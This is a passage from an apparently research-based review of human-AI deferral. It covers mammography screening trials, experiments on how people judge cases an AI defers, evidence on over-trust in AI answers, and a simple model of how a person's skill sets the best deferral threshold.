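The AI cleared 19,917 scans, which reduced human readings by 63.6%. The new method found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary double reading. But the share of women recalled rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, too large an increase to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading.

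The team found the extra cancers because the AI helped radiologists read scans, not because it deferred to them, since clearing a scan can't find a cancer. Among the scans that people read under both methods, radiologists found 228 cancers with the AI's help and 187 without it. The AI also cleared 11 scans in which ordinary double reading found cancer. If it had cleared the same scans but given no help with the others, the team would have found about 187 cancers, 11 fewer than double reading, with just over a third of the work.

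That loss is about 6% of the cancers that double reading found. In PRAIM, the cancers in normal-tagged scans made up about 1% of those found in the AI group. The type of scan may explain part of the difference, because 9 of the 11 cancers that the Spanish AI cleared were in scans made with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that builds a layered image of the breast. The normal tag in PRAIM may also have led radiologists to overlook some cancers that an independent reader would have found.

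### What each design can establish

A simulation can measure the AI's accuracy on the scans it answers, but relies on an assumption about how accurate people will be on the rest. PRAIM shows how radiologists respond to tags and warnings when they make the final decision, so it is evidence about AI advice. MASAI shows the effect of a complete package on screening, and its random assignment protects against bias. AITIC comes closest to testing deferral in practice, although the effect of the AI's help on the deferred scans has to be separated from the effect of clearing the others.

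PRAIM, MASAI and AITIC all compared reading by people and AI together with double reading by people. That is the right comparison for a clinic deciding whether to change how it reads scans. Complementarity also requires the team to beat the AI alone, which these studies' comparisons don't test.

None of the studies relies on a single figure for team accuracy, which would be misleading for a rare disease. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a system that calls every scan normal is right 99.4% of the time but finds no cancers. The table applies this cancer rate to Leibig and colleagues' results from the two new sites, including results for two other settings of their cut-offs.

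| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every scan normal | 0% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Deferral, set for few false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Deferral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Deferral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Overall accuracy is almost the same as specificity in every row except the first, because nearly all the women are healthy. The setting that finds the most cancers has the lowest accuracy. A deferral rule that maximized accuracy would therefore miss many cancers if that avoided a slightly larger number of false alarms.

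A screening programme has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to find one more cancer. When λ is 0.5, CoDoC gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, this means one missed cancer counts as much as about 166 false alarms.

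## Do people judge as well once they are told that the AI has deferred?

Telling people that an AI has deferred can change how well they judge the case, but the two main experiments on this found different effects. People looking for animals in wildlife photographs were more accurate when they saw a deferral notice. Hospital clinicians who saw a similar notice missed more of the treatments their patients needed.

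Most estimates of team accuracy assume that being told the AI has deferred doesn't change how well people judge, because they reuse answers people gave on their own. For example, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, compared an AI with nine physicians who looked for signs of a dangerous lung condition in chest X-rays. The AI alone was right on 84.7% of the X-rays and the physicians on 80.8%. The AI was uncertain about 20.8% of the X-rays, and on those the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%. Using the physicians' answers for those X-rays raised accuracy to 86.9%.

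The physicians read these X-rays without knowing which ones the AI was unsure about, so the estimate of 86.9% holds only if they would do equally well if told that the AI had deferred.

### Four messages about the same kind of picture

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption with pictures that their Serengeti filter had deferred. They recruited 198 people through Prolific and taught them to look for animals in camera-trap pictures. Participants learned that an AI would help them but would sometimes defer, and they practised on ten pictures, nine of which the AI got right. They then rated 80 new pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal".

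The researchers didn't tell participants that the AI had deferred on all 80 pictures. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess, and 20 with both the notice and the guess. Half the pictures contained an animal, and the AI's guess was right on exactly half. The table shows how often participants were right. The paper reports the figures for the two conditions without the AI's guess, and the other two are calculated from its averages.

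| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling participants only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took this as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They recommend that future experiments record how long people spend on each picture, which would help test this.

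Everyone saw all four messages in the same session, so they knew about the AI even when a picture came without a message. The 58.4% therefore isn't quite a measure of how people judge when no AI is involved. Some participants may have taken less care on pictures that had no deferral notice, in which case part of the 3.5 points reflects that rather than extra care on the deferred pictures.

Two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures also took the survey, and both did better with the notice. Two people are too few to show that experts in general would benefit, and the researchers don't expect their results to hold for every kind of task or level of expertise.

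### Why the AI's guess did more harm than good

Participants who saw only the AI's guess were right on 41.9% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, which is worse than chance. Accuracy on these pictures was 50.6% with the other three messages. Compared with no message, seeing the guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on pictures the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on pictures the AI got right. There were equal numbers of both, so the overall loss was about 1.8 points.

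Bondi and colleagues' explanation is that people and the AI tend to get the same pictures wrong. When participants couldn't see the AI's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Showing a correct guess could therefore improve fewer answers than showing a wrong one could spoil. Seeing the guess also raised participants' agreement with the AI more when their confidence was low (11.6 points) than when it was high (4.5 points).

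The size of the two effects fits this explanation. Without the guess, about 34% of answers disagreed with the AI when it was right, and about 50% disagreed when it was wrong. Showing the guess changed roughly one in six of the disagreeing answers in both cases. Participants were therefore about equally likely to follow good and bad guesses, but the bad guesses changed a larger share of all answers because more answers had disagreed with the AI to begin with.

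The harm also depends on how often the AI's guess is right. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the pictures that the filter would defer, compared with 50% in the experiment. If people reacted the same way to the full set, showing them the guess would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points. Showing the guess would help if the AI were right on more than about 63% of deferred pictures.

The AI's wrong guesses did less harm when participants also saw the deferral notice. With both, they were right about half the time on the pictures the AI got wrong, so the notice seems to have made them more cautious about the guess. But they still did best with the notice alone.

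### When the AI defers on only part of a case

In medicine, an AI may answer one question about a patient and defer on another. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied this with patients in hospital for acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, and each has its own treatment, so the clinician makes three decisions about each patient. This is an advice setting because the clinician makes all three whether or not the AI gives a prediction.

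The researchers recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each judged nine written cases based on real patients, with a medical history, test results and a chest X-ray. Everyone judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some. When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

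The AI had made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients. The researchers withheld 28 of them, which they knew were nearly all wrong. The table shows how clinicians did on those 28.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
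| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Seeing wrong predictions made clinicians miss more needed treatments and give more unneeded ones. When the AI withheld those predictions, unneeded treatments returned to their original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI (p < 0.05). Their overall treatment accuracy was seven points lower than without AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was five points higher when the AI withheld wrong predictions than when it showed them, but the researchers tested each AI group only against the cases without AI, so this difference could also be due to chance.

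The results for diagnosis are more favorable to deferral. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had named in advance as their main measure, was 62% with deferral and 63% without AI. The increase in missed diseases wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that deferral leads to missed treatments is weaker because the main measure showed no clear harm. But treatment is what affects patients, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat acute respiratory failure may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

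### Training and earlier use of AI

Longer medical training didn't seem to prevent missed treatments. When the AI deferred, the share of needed treatments missed rose by 11 points among the 191 physicians and by 10 points among the 66 physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training. The two groups differed more in overall accuracy. Seeing wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and withholding the predictions restored 13 of those points. Among physicians, accuracy fell by 10 points, and withholding the predictions restored only two.

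Earlier use of AI appeared to matter more. Missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Clinicians may learn from experience that a deferral gives no information about the patient.

But the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and any of these differences could explain the result. Only 37 of them were in the group that saw deferrals. Their advantage was much smaller for diagnosis, where missed diseases rose by five points among experienced clinicians and eight points among the others. Jabbour and colleagues treated these comparisons as exploratory and didn't test whether they were statistically significant.

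### Why clinicians may have missed more treatments

Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. They might assume, for example, that an AI would report pneumonia if the X-ray showed clear signs of it. This assumption would explain why missed diseases rose from 39% to 46% while wrong diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%, which left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

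The treatment decisions fit this explanation less well. Clinicians missed more needed treatments but didn't give fewer unneeded ones. They had also confirmed, before seeing any deferrals, that a deferral was neutral, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because someone can choose the right definition on a quiz and still be influenced by a missing prediction when judging a patient.

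Another possibility is that the predictions on the screen drew clinicians' attention away from the condition the AI had deferred on. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the AI gives a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia, a clinician may focus on heart failure and forget that the patient could have both.

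Both explanations predict more missed diseases, so the published results can't distinguish between them, but a more detailed comparison might. If attention is the cause, clinicians should miss pneumonia more often when the AI shows that heart failure is likely than when it shows that it is unlikely. Researchers could also withhold all three predictions. If clinicians still missed more treatments, the cause couldn't be attention to the other predictions.

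Deferral also made cases seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated difficulty at an average of 1.17 without AI, 1.20 when they saw every prediction and 1.27 when the AI deferred. Perceived difficulty might make clinicians hesitate to treat, but it doesn't explain much of the increase in missed treatments by itself. The difficulty rating rose by about the same amount among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before (0.12) and those who hadn't (0.11), while missed treatments rose by two points in the first group and 13 in the second.

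### How far to trust the clinical result

Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which a working AI couldn't do. This let them study how clinicians react to a deferral without also testing how well the AI recognizes its mistakes. A real system with a confidence threshold would withhold many correct predictions and show some wrong ones, so the 55% treatment accuracy may not apply to it.

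The order of the cases is a more serious problem for the comparison with unaided clinicians, because the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians may have been more tired or hurried when they reached the deferrals. Missed treatments rose to almost the same level in both AI groups (41% and 42%). Wrong predictions can explain the rise in the group that saw them, but tiredness could have contributed in both groups.

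There is some evidence against tiredness as the explanation. On the other 107 predictions, which both groups saw and which were mostly right, clinicians missed no more treatments in the later cases, with AI, than in the earlier ones without it. But the accurate predictions may have hidden any effect of tiredness. A third group that judged all nine cases without AI would have given a better comparison. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random and both groups saw their AI cases last.

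The cases were also written descriptions in an online survey that took about 20 minutes. Clinicians treating real patients may feel more pressure to be right, which could change how much they rely on the AI. They could also have more training with it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that training clinicians to keep considering the conditions on which the AI defers could reduce missed treatments.

### Why the experiments found different effects

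The wildlife task had one question per picture, so a deferral notice drew attention to the participant's only decision. In the clinical task, the AI made several predictions for each patient, so when it deferred on one, the others could compete for the clinician's attention.

The participants also differed. Bondi and colleagues paid members of the public a flat £7 to look at 80 pictures, and some may have been able to try harder when a notice suggested that a picture was hard. Clinicians may already have been trying hard on every case, leaving less room for improvement. Neither experiment tested this. A study would need to give both groups the same task to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having several questions.

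The results may also be less different than they look. Bondi and colleagues measured overall accuracy on a set of pictures, half of which contained an animal. If the notice had made people more likely to answer "no animal", they would have missed more animals but raised fewer false alarms, and the two changes could have cancelled out in overall accuracy. Roughly the same thing happened with the clinicians' diagnoses.

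The reason people are given for a deferral may matter too. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that users interpret an abstention in light of that reason. Telling people that a picture is hard might encourage more care than giving no reason, but neither the wildlife experiment nor the clinical one compared different reasons.

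In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment with distorted photographs, participants who knew about the deferral did about as well as those who didn't. With about 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3.5 points. The deferred photographs also suited people's abilities, so participants may have had little reason to concentrate harder. Both groups were more confident in their ability than people who labelled a random selection of photographs.

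### The mix of deferred cases

Even if the notice has no effect, a person's accuracy on one case can depend on which other cases the AI defers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) told 226 participants that an AI had passed them 150 pictures of galaxies to sort into smooth and non-smooth. One group received equal numbers of each kind. In the other two groups, 90% of the pictures were of one kind. All the pictures came from the same collection.

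Participants were right about 75% of the time with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones. They did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. When smooth galaxies were common, participants correctly identified 86% of the rare non-smooth ones. They seem to have expected a more even mix and given the less common answer too often.

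Participants' answers after long runs of the same answer support this explanation. In the groups with an uneven mix, the longer the run, the more likely participants were to be wrong when they switched. They never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to correct their expectations.

A deferral system can itself produce an uneven mix of cases. When Pesenti and colleagues made one kind of galaxy rare in an AI's training data, that kind made up about 90% of the deferred pictures under two of the three deferral methods they tested. The AI had seen too few examples to judge that kind confidently. The researchers suggest warning people that deferred cases may be mostly of one kind, but they didn't test whether a warning helps.

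### What this means for simulated team accuracy

The Serengeti filter defers only 1% of pictures, so a 3.5-point improvement on those pictures from the notice would raise team accuracy by less than 0.04 points.

It matters more in Farzaneh and colleagues' simulation, where the AI defers 20.8% of X-rays. The table shows how the team's accuracy would change if physicians' accuracy on those X-rays changed about as much as people's accuracy did in the two main experiments.

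| Change in physicians' accuracy on deferred X-rays | Team accuracy | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points higher | 87.6% | 2.9 points |
| No change, as the simulation assumes | 86.9% | 2.2 points |
| 7 points lower | 85.4% | 0.7 points |
| 10.6 points lower | 84.7% | None |

These are illustrations, because nobody has tested how the physicians in that study would respond to a deferral. The seven-point fall among Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians could also be due to chance. But a simulation based on human answers collected separately could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and even a moderate error would be large compared with the gain from deferral.

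A change in the kinds of errors people make can matter even when accuracy hardly changes. In the German mammography simulation, the AI deferred a little over a third of scans, and cancer was about as common among them as among all scans. Suppose a deferral notice made radiologists miss an extra 11% of the cancers in those scans, the same increase as in the clinicians' missed treatments. The team's sensitivity would fall from 89.8% to about 86%, below a single radiologist's 87.2%. Yet overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.02 percentage points, because there are only 6 cancers per 1,000 women.

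Nobody has shown that radiologists would react this way. Reading a scan to answer one main question may be more like judging a wildlife picture than diagnosing a patient with three possible diseases. To find out, researchers would have to give radiologists the deferred scans with the actual deferral notice, and count missed cancers and false alarms separately.

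## Do people over-trust the answers the AI does give?

The evidence so far doesn't show that people trust an AI's answers too much once they have seen it defer on other cases. In one of the closest tests, 599 people rated an AI's wrong answers about equally accurate whether or not it sometimes refused to answer. In other experiments, people often accepted an AI's wrong answers but also rejected many right ones. When the AI is usually right, rejecting right answers can reduce accuracy more than accepting wrong ones does.

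### The over-trust hypothesis

The hypothesis is that when an AI defers on some cases, people check its remaining answers less than they would check the same answers from an AI that never defers, and so correct fewer of the errors in them. This can happen only in the advice setting, because under delegation nobody checks the cases the AI answers.

Some of the answers an AI gives will always be wrong, because its confidence is an imperfect guide to its mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published measurements of language models on factual questions. Typically, a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 70–85% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold over half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. The remaining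 errors are ones the AI was confident about, so its confidence score won't help a person find them.

Deferral could lose its benefit if it leads people to check the AI's other answers less. In Jain and colleagues' first fact-checking experiment, deferral added about 31 correct verdicts and left about 125 errors among the answers the AI did give. Nobody reviewed those answers, but suppose reviewers would normally have corrected a quarter of the errors. If seeing deferrals made them stop checking, about 31 errors would go uncorrected, cancelling the gain from deferral.

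Some extra trust is justified, though. The fact-checking AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences and 92.4% of the ones it answered, so deferring cut the chance of a wrong answer from 12.3% to 7.6%. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals any error, and catching an error is worth ten minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 10%, so a reviewer should check every answer if the AI never defers, and none if it defers its least certain sentences. Reviewers who stopped checking would let every remaining error through, but they wouldn't be trusting the AI too much. Over-trust means checking less than the AI's accuracy on answered cases justifies, for example by treating answers that are 92% reliable as if they were 99% reliable.

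### How to test it

A direct test would show two groups the same AI answers, some of them wrong. One group would also see the AI defer on other cases. The second group would judge those cases with no mention of the AI, so that both groups did the same work. If the second group instead saw the AI's uncertain answers, it would see more of the AI's mistakes and might trust the AI less for that reason.

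To separate justified trust from over-trust, the researchers could tell both groups how often the AI is right on the answers they see. The first group would then learn nothing more from the deferrals about the overall accuracy of those answers, so they would have no good reason to check them less.

A study of over-trust would have to count accepted wrong answers and rejected right answers separately, and it would need a good measure of checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The chatbot's replies contained planted errors. People who let more of the errors into their work copied and pasted more often, and tended to skip reading the task carefully at the start. Some hesitated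 over a reply and asked the chatbot about it but accepted the error anyway, so a follow-up question to the same AI is a poor measure of checking.

### What happened when an AI declined to answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each of their 599 participants saw an AI's replies to 18 general questions, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. For four other groups, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions, with or without a short reason, and half of its remaining answers were right. The table shows how accurate participants thought the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

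| Refusals | Reason given | Rating of right answers | Rating of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| 2 of 18 | No | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| 2 of 18 | Yes | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| 4 of 18 | No | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| 4 of 18 | Yes | 3.91 | 3.16 |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The largest increase for wrong answers was 0.10 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18 points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

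Participants also guessed how confident the AI was, from 0 to 100. Their guesses for wrong answers averaged 3.6 points higher in the groups that saw refusals. Over-trust would produce a difference in this direction, but this one could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The experiment measured opinions, and participants didn't have to decide whether to check or use an answer. The refusals were also unrelated to the quality of the other answers, half of which were wrong in every group. An advantage of this design is that any extra trust would have been unjustified. But participants saw so many poor answers that they may have had little chance to build trust. An AI that deferred its uncertain cases would usually be right on the rest, so people might become less careful.

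An earlier experiment also found no sign that abstaining raises trust. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from a simulated AI. For ten ambiguous phrases, one group saw correct suggestions, another saw wrong ones, and a third saw none because the system abstained. Participants rated the abstaining system 5.72 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.78 for the system that was always right and 5.88 for the one that was wrong on ambiguous phrases. But the abstaining system never made a wrong suggestion, so the experiment couldn't show whether its users would have caught one.

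Jabbour and colleagues' hospital study was closer to the ideal design, because two groups of clinicians saw the same 107 AI predictions and only one group also saw deferrals. The table shows how clinicians performed on the conditions covered by those predictions.

| | No AI | AI never deferred | AI sometimes deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| Correct diagnoses | 80% | 86% | 86% |

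Clinicians who saw deferrals did at least as well on the remaining predictions as those who didn't, but this result combines right and wrong predictions. The AI was right on 91% of those remaining predictions, so clinicians who followed it more closely could have become more accurate overall while also accepting more of its mistakes. The group without deferrals also saw the 28 predictions, most of them wrong, that the AI withheld from the other group, which may have made those clinicians more cautious. The comparison therefore can't rule out that clinicians who saw deferrals over-trusted the AI's wrong predictions.

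### What people make of an AI's doubts

An AI can also express doubt while giving an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well.

The wording of an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began with the more neutral "I would answer it's", and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgments, and small differences between phrases mean little.

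These results show that expressing doubt about an answer makes people rely on it less. The over-trust hypothesis concerns the answers given without any expressed doubt. Research on misinformation describes a similar risk, called the implied truth effect. If a social network puts warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume that the headlines without warnings are true. But a headline may have no warning because nobody has checked it. An AI with a confidence threshold, however, answers only when its confidence is above that threshold, so some extra trust in its answers is reasonable.

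Deferral also gives people only a rough idea of the AI's confidence, since an answer just above the threshold looks the same as one that is almost certain. Matching the wording to the AI's confidence can help. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people's confidence in three language models' answers matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' own confidence did. When the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched each model's confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

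### When information about uncertainty reduces checking

Showing people more detail about an AI's uncertainty can make them check its answers less. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before making a yes-or-no decision. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or coloured highlights on uncertain words.

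People who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often (25% against 34%). The researchers suggest that the diagram helped people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. This supports the idea that people check less when an AI shows its uncertainty. But accuracy was not clearly lower with the diagram (64.6%) than without it (65.7%), perhaps because checking did not help much on such hard questions.

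People who saw the highlighted words checked about as often as those without uncertainty information, but they agreed with the AI 73% of the time instead of 67%. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers. Because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

Explanations and links to sources can also affect whether people notice that an answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so links may be a better safeguard than explanations on the cases an AI answers. Links can't help much if people ignore them, though, and according to the paper, participants in an earlier experiment on AI search rarely opened them.

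People may also put in less effort because the AI is more accurate, as participants did in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Deferral raises the accuracy of the answers people see, so it could have a similar effect whether or not they notice any deferrals. But that experiment varied the AI's quality and didn't test deferral.

### Learning how much to trust the answers

People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI if they get quick feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each of 50 trials whether their judgment was correct. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Learning was harder when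 high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of participants in that group failed to adjust.

Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with this formula:

**log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))**

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The number b measures general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly the person responds to its confidence. Someone who takes the AI's confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. If deferrals caused over-trust, we would expect them to raise b by more than the AI's accuracy justifies.

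At the start of the experiment, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A person with these average values would treat 50% confidence as about 65% and 90% confidence as about 89%, so they would over-trust the AI when it was uncertain and trust it about the right amount when it was confident. However, w varied widely between participants.

Learning could be much slower with a deferral system, because people would see few mistakes. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 mistakes in 50 trials. If an AI is right on 95% of the cases it answers, a person would see 25 mistakes only after about 500 answers, and would have to find out each time whether the AI was right.

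### Why people can trust an AI both too much and too little

The same person can rely on an AI both too much and too little, because researchers measure over-reliance by how often people accept wrong answers and under-reliance by how often they reject right ones. Someone who accepts 80% of answers at random, for example, accepts 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 20% of the right ones. The evidence of over-trust therefore does not necessarily conflict with the evidence that fact-checkers and radiologists make too little use of a confident AI.

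Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study trusted the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. When given no information about uncertainty, they accepted about 52% of its wrong answers and rejected about 17% of its right ones. Trusting every answer less would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. To reduce both errors, people have to get better at telling which answers are wrong.

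The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may also have trusted the AI too little. The AI was right on about 74% of all 135 predictions. After it withheld 28 of them, most of which were wrong, it was right on 91% of the rest. On those remaining predictions, clinicians who saw deferrals made the correct treatment decision only 83% of the time, eight points less than if they had always followed the AI. They may not have realised how reliable those predictions were.

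### What over-trust costs when the AI is usually right

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right. A person reviews every answer and can overrule it. Over-trust can affect only the five wrong answers, and even a careful reviewer would miss some of those. The table shows the result for different reviewers. The last two rows use the rates at which participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study rejected right and wrong answers.

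| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overruled | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Careful | 3 | 1 | 97 |
| Careful but too suspicious | 3 | 8 | 90 |
| Typical participant, no uncertainty information | 2 | 16 | 81 |
| Typical participant, uncertain words highlighted | 2 | 11 | 86 |

The team would lose two right answers if seeing deferrals made the careful reviewer accept everything, and seven if the reviewer became too suspicious instead. The highlighted words made no difference to accuracy when half the answers were wrong, but they would help here because they made people accept more answers. The last two rows probably exaggerate the losses, since people might overrule an AI less often if it were right 95% of the time.

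Because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, reviewing makes the team less accurate unless the reviewer is at least 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants were less than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one when they had no information about uncertainty.

Counting all errors equally can hide the harm from over-trust. Suppose the AI clears 100 scans, five of which show cancer. A reviewer who accepts every answer makes five errors. A suspicious reviewer who finds three of the cancers but sends eight healthy women for unnecessary tests makes ten. The suspicious reviewer still does better if missing a cancer is more than about 2.7 times as bad as an unnecessary test.

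The German PRAIM study suggests that the loss might be small in real screening, where cancers are much rarer. Among scans tagged as normal, radiologists found cancer slightly less often when they used the AI. Even if trusting the tag too much caused the whole difference, that would be about one missed cancer per 10,000 such scans.

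## How does the person's skill change the best deferral rate?

The more accurate a person is, the more cases an AI should defer to them. In a simple model, raising the person's accuracy from 60% to 70% raises the best deferral rate from 20% to 40%. But team accuracy falls only slightly when the rate is a little too high or too low, so a rough estimate of the person's skill is often enough. Larger errors in the rate can leave the team less accurate than the AI alone.

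### The best threshold is the person's accuracy

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with calibrated confidence, c, and a person has the same accuracy, h, on every case. Each case should go to whoever is more likely to get it right, so the AI should defer whenever c is below h.

The deferral rate depends on how many cases fall below that threshold. If every level of confidence from 50% to 100% is equally common, the share below h is 2h − 1. The AI answers the rest, and its average accuracy on them is halfway between h and 1. The accounting identity then gives:

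**team accuracy = (2h − 1) × h + 2(1 − h) × (1 + h)/2 = h² − h + 1**

The AI alone is right 75% of the time. The team's accuracy is higher than the AI's by (h − 0.5)² and higher than the person's by (1 − h)², where h is the person's accuracy. The team is no more accurate than its better member if the person can only guess or is always right. Its advantage over the better member is largest, at 6.25 percentage points, when the person is as accurate as the AI.

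The table shows the results for people of different skill levels. The last column shows the results when the AI uses a 70% threshold for everyone.

| Person's accuracy | Best deferral rate | Team accuracy at the best rate | Team accuracy with a 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 75.3% | 73% |
| 60% | 20% | 76% | 75% |
| 70% | 40% | 79% | 79% |
| 90% | 80% | 91% | 87% |

The best threshold doesn't depend on how common each level of confidence is, but the deferral rate does. Many AI systems are highly confident most of the time, so they would defer less often than the table suggests. In Jain and colleagues' first fact-checking experiment, 14.6% of sentences had a confidence of 62% or lower, compared with 24% under the even spread assumed here.

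### What one threshold for everyone costs

If the AI defers whenever its confidence is below 70%, a person who is right 60% of the time doesn't change the team's accuracy. They help on cases where the AI's confidence is below 60%, but do equal harm on cases where it is between 60% and 70%. A person who is right 55% of the time makes the team two points less accurate than the AI alone. A very skilled person still helps, but the AI keeps many cases that this person would have judged better.

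If the threshold is t, team accuracy is (t − h)² below the best possible. A threshold that is 5 points too high or too low reduces team accuracy by only 0.25 points, while one that is 20 points off reduces it by 4 points. Small errors do little harm because they affect only cases where the person and the AI are almost equally accurate.

The average benefit of giving each person their own threshold equals the variance of their skill. Suppose half the people in a group are right 60% of the time and the other half 80%. Team accuracy averages 79% if everyone has a threshold of 70%. Individual thresholds raise it to 80%, a gain of only one point even though the two halves differ in skill by 20 points.

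This may explain a result from Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study. Participants' answers to comprehension questions, their effort and their accuracy on the first few statements helped predict how well they would judge later ones. Yet tailoring the deferral rule to these differences didn't substantially improve predicted accuracy. The researchers similarly explain that when a rule is already the best one for the whole group, small adjustments to it have very small effects. The result is a prediction, since no participant worked under a tailored rule.

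### When people do worse on harder cases

Now suppose that the person's accuracy rises with the AI's confidence, instead of being the same on every case:

**h(c) = 0.4 + 0.4c**

This person is right 60% of the time when the AI can only guess and 80% of the time when the AI is certain, so their average is still 70%. The AI should defer when its confidence, c, is below the person's accuracy at that confidence, h(c), which is the case up to a confidence of about 67%. The best deferral rate is therefore 33%, compared with 40% for someone who is right 70% of the time on every case.

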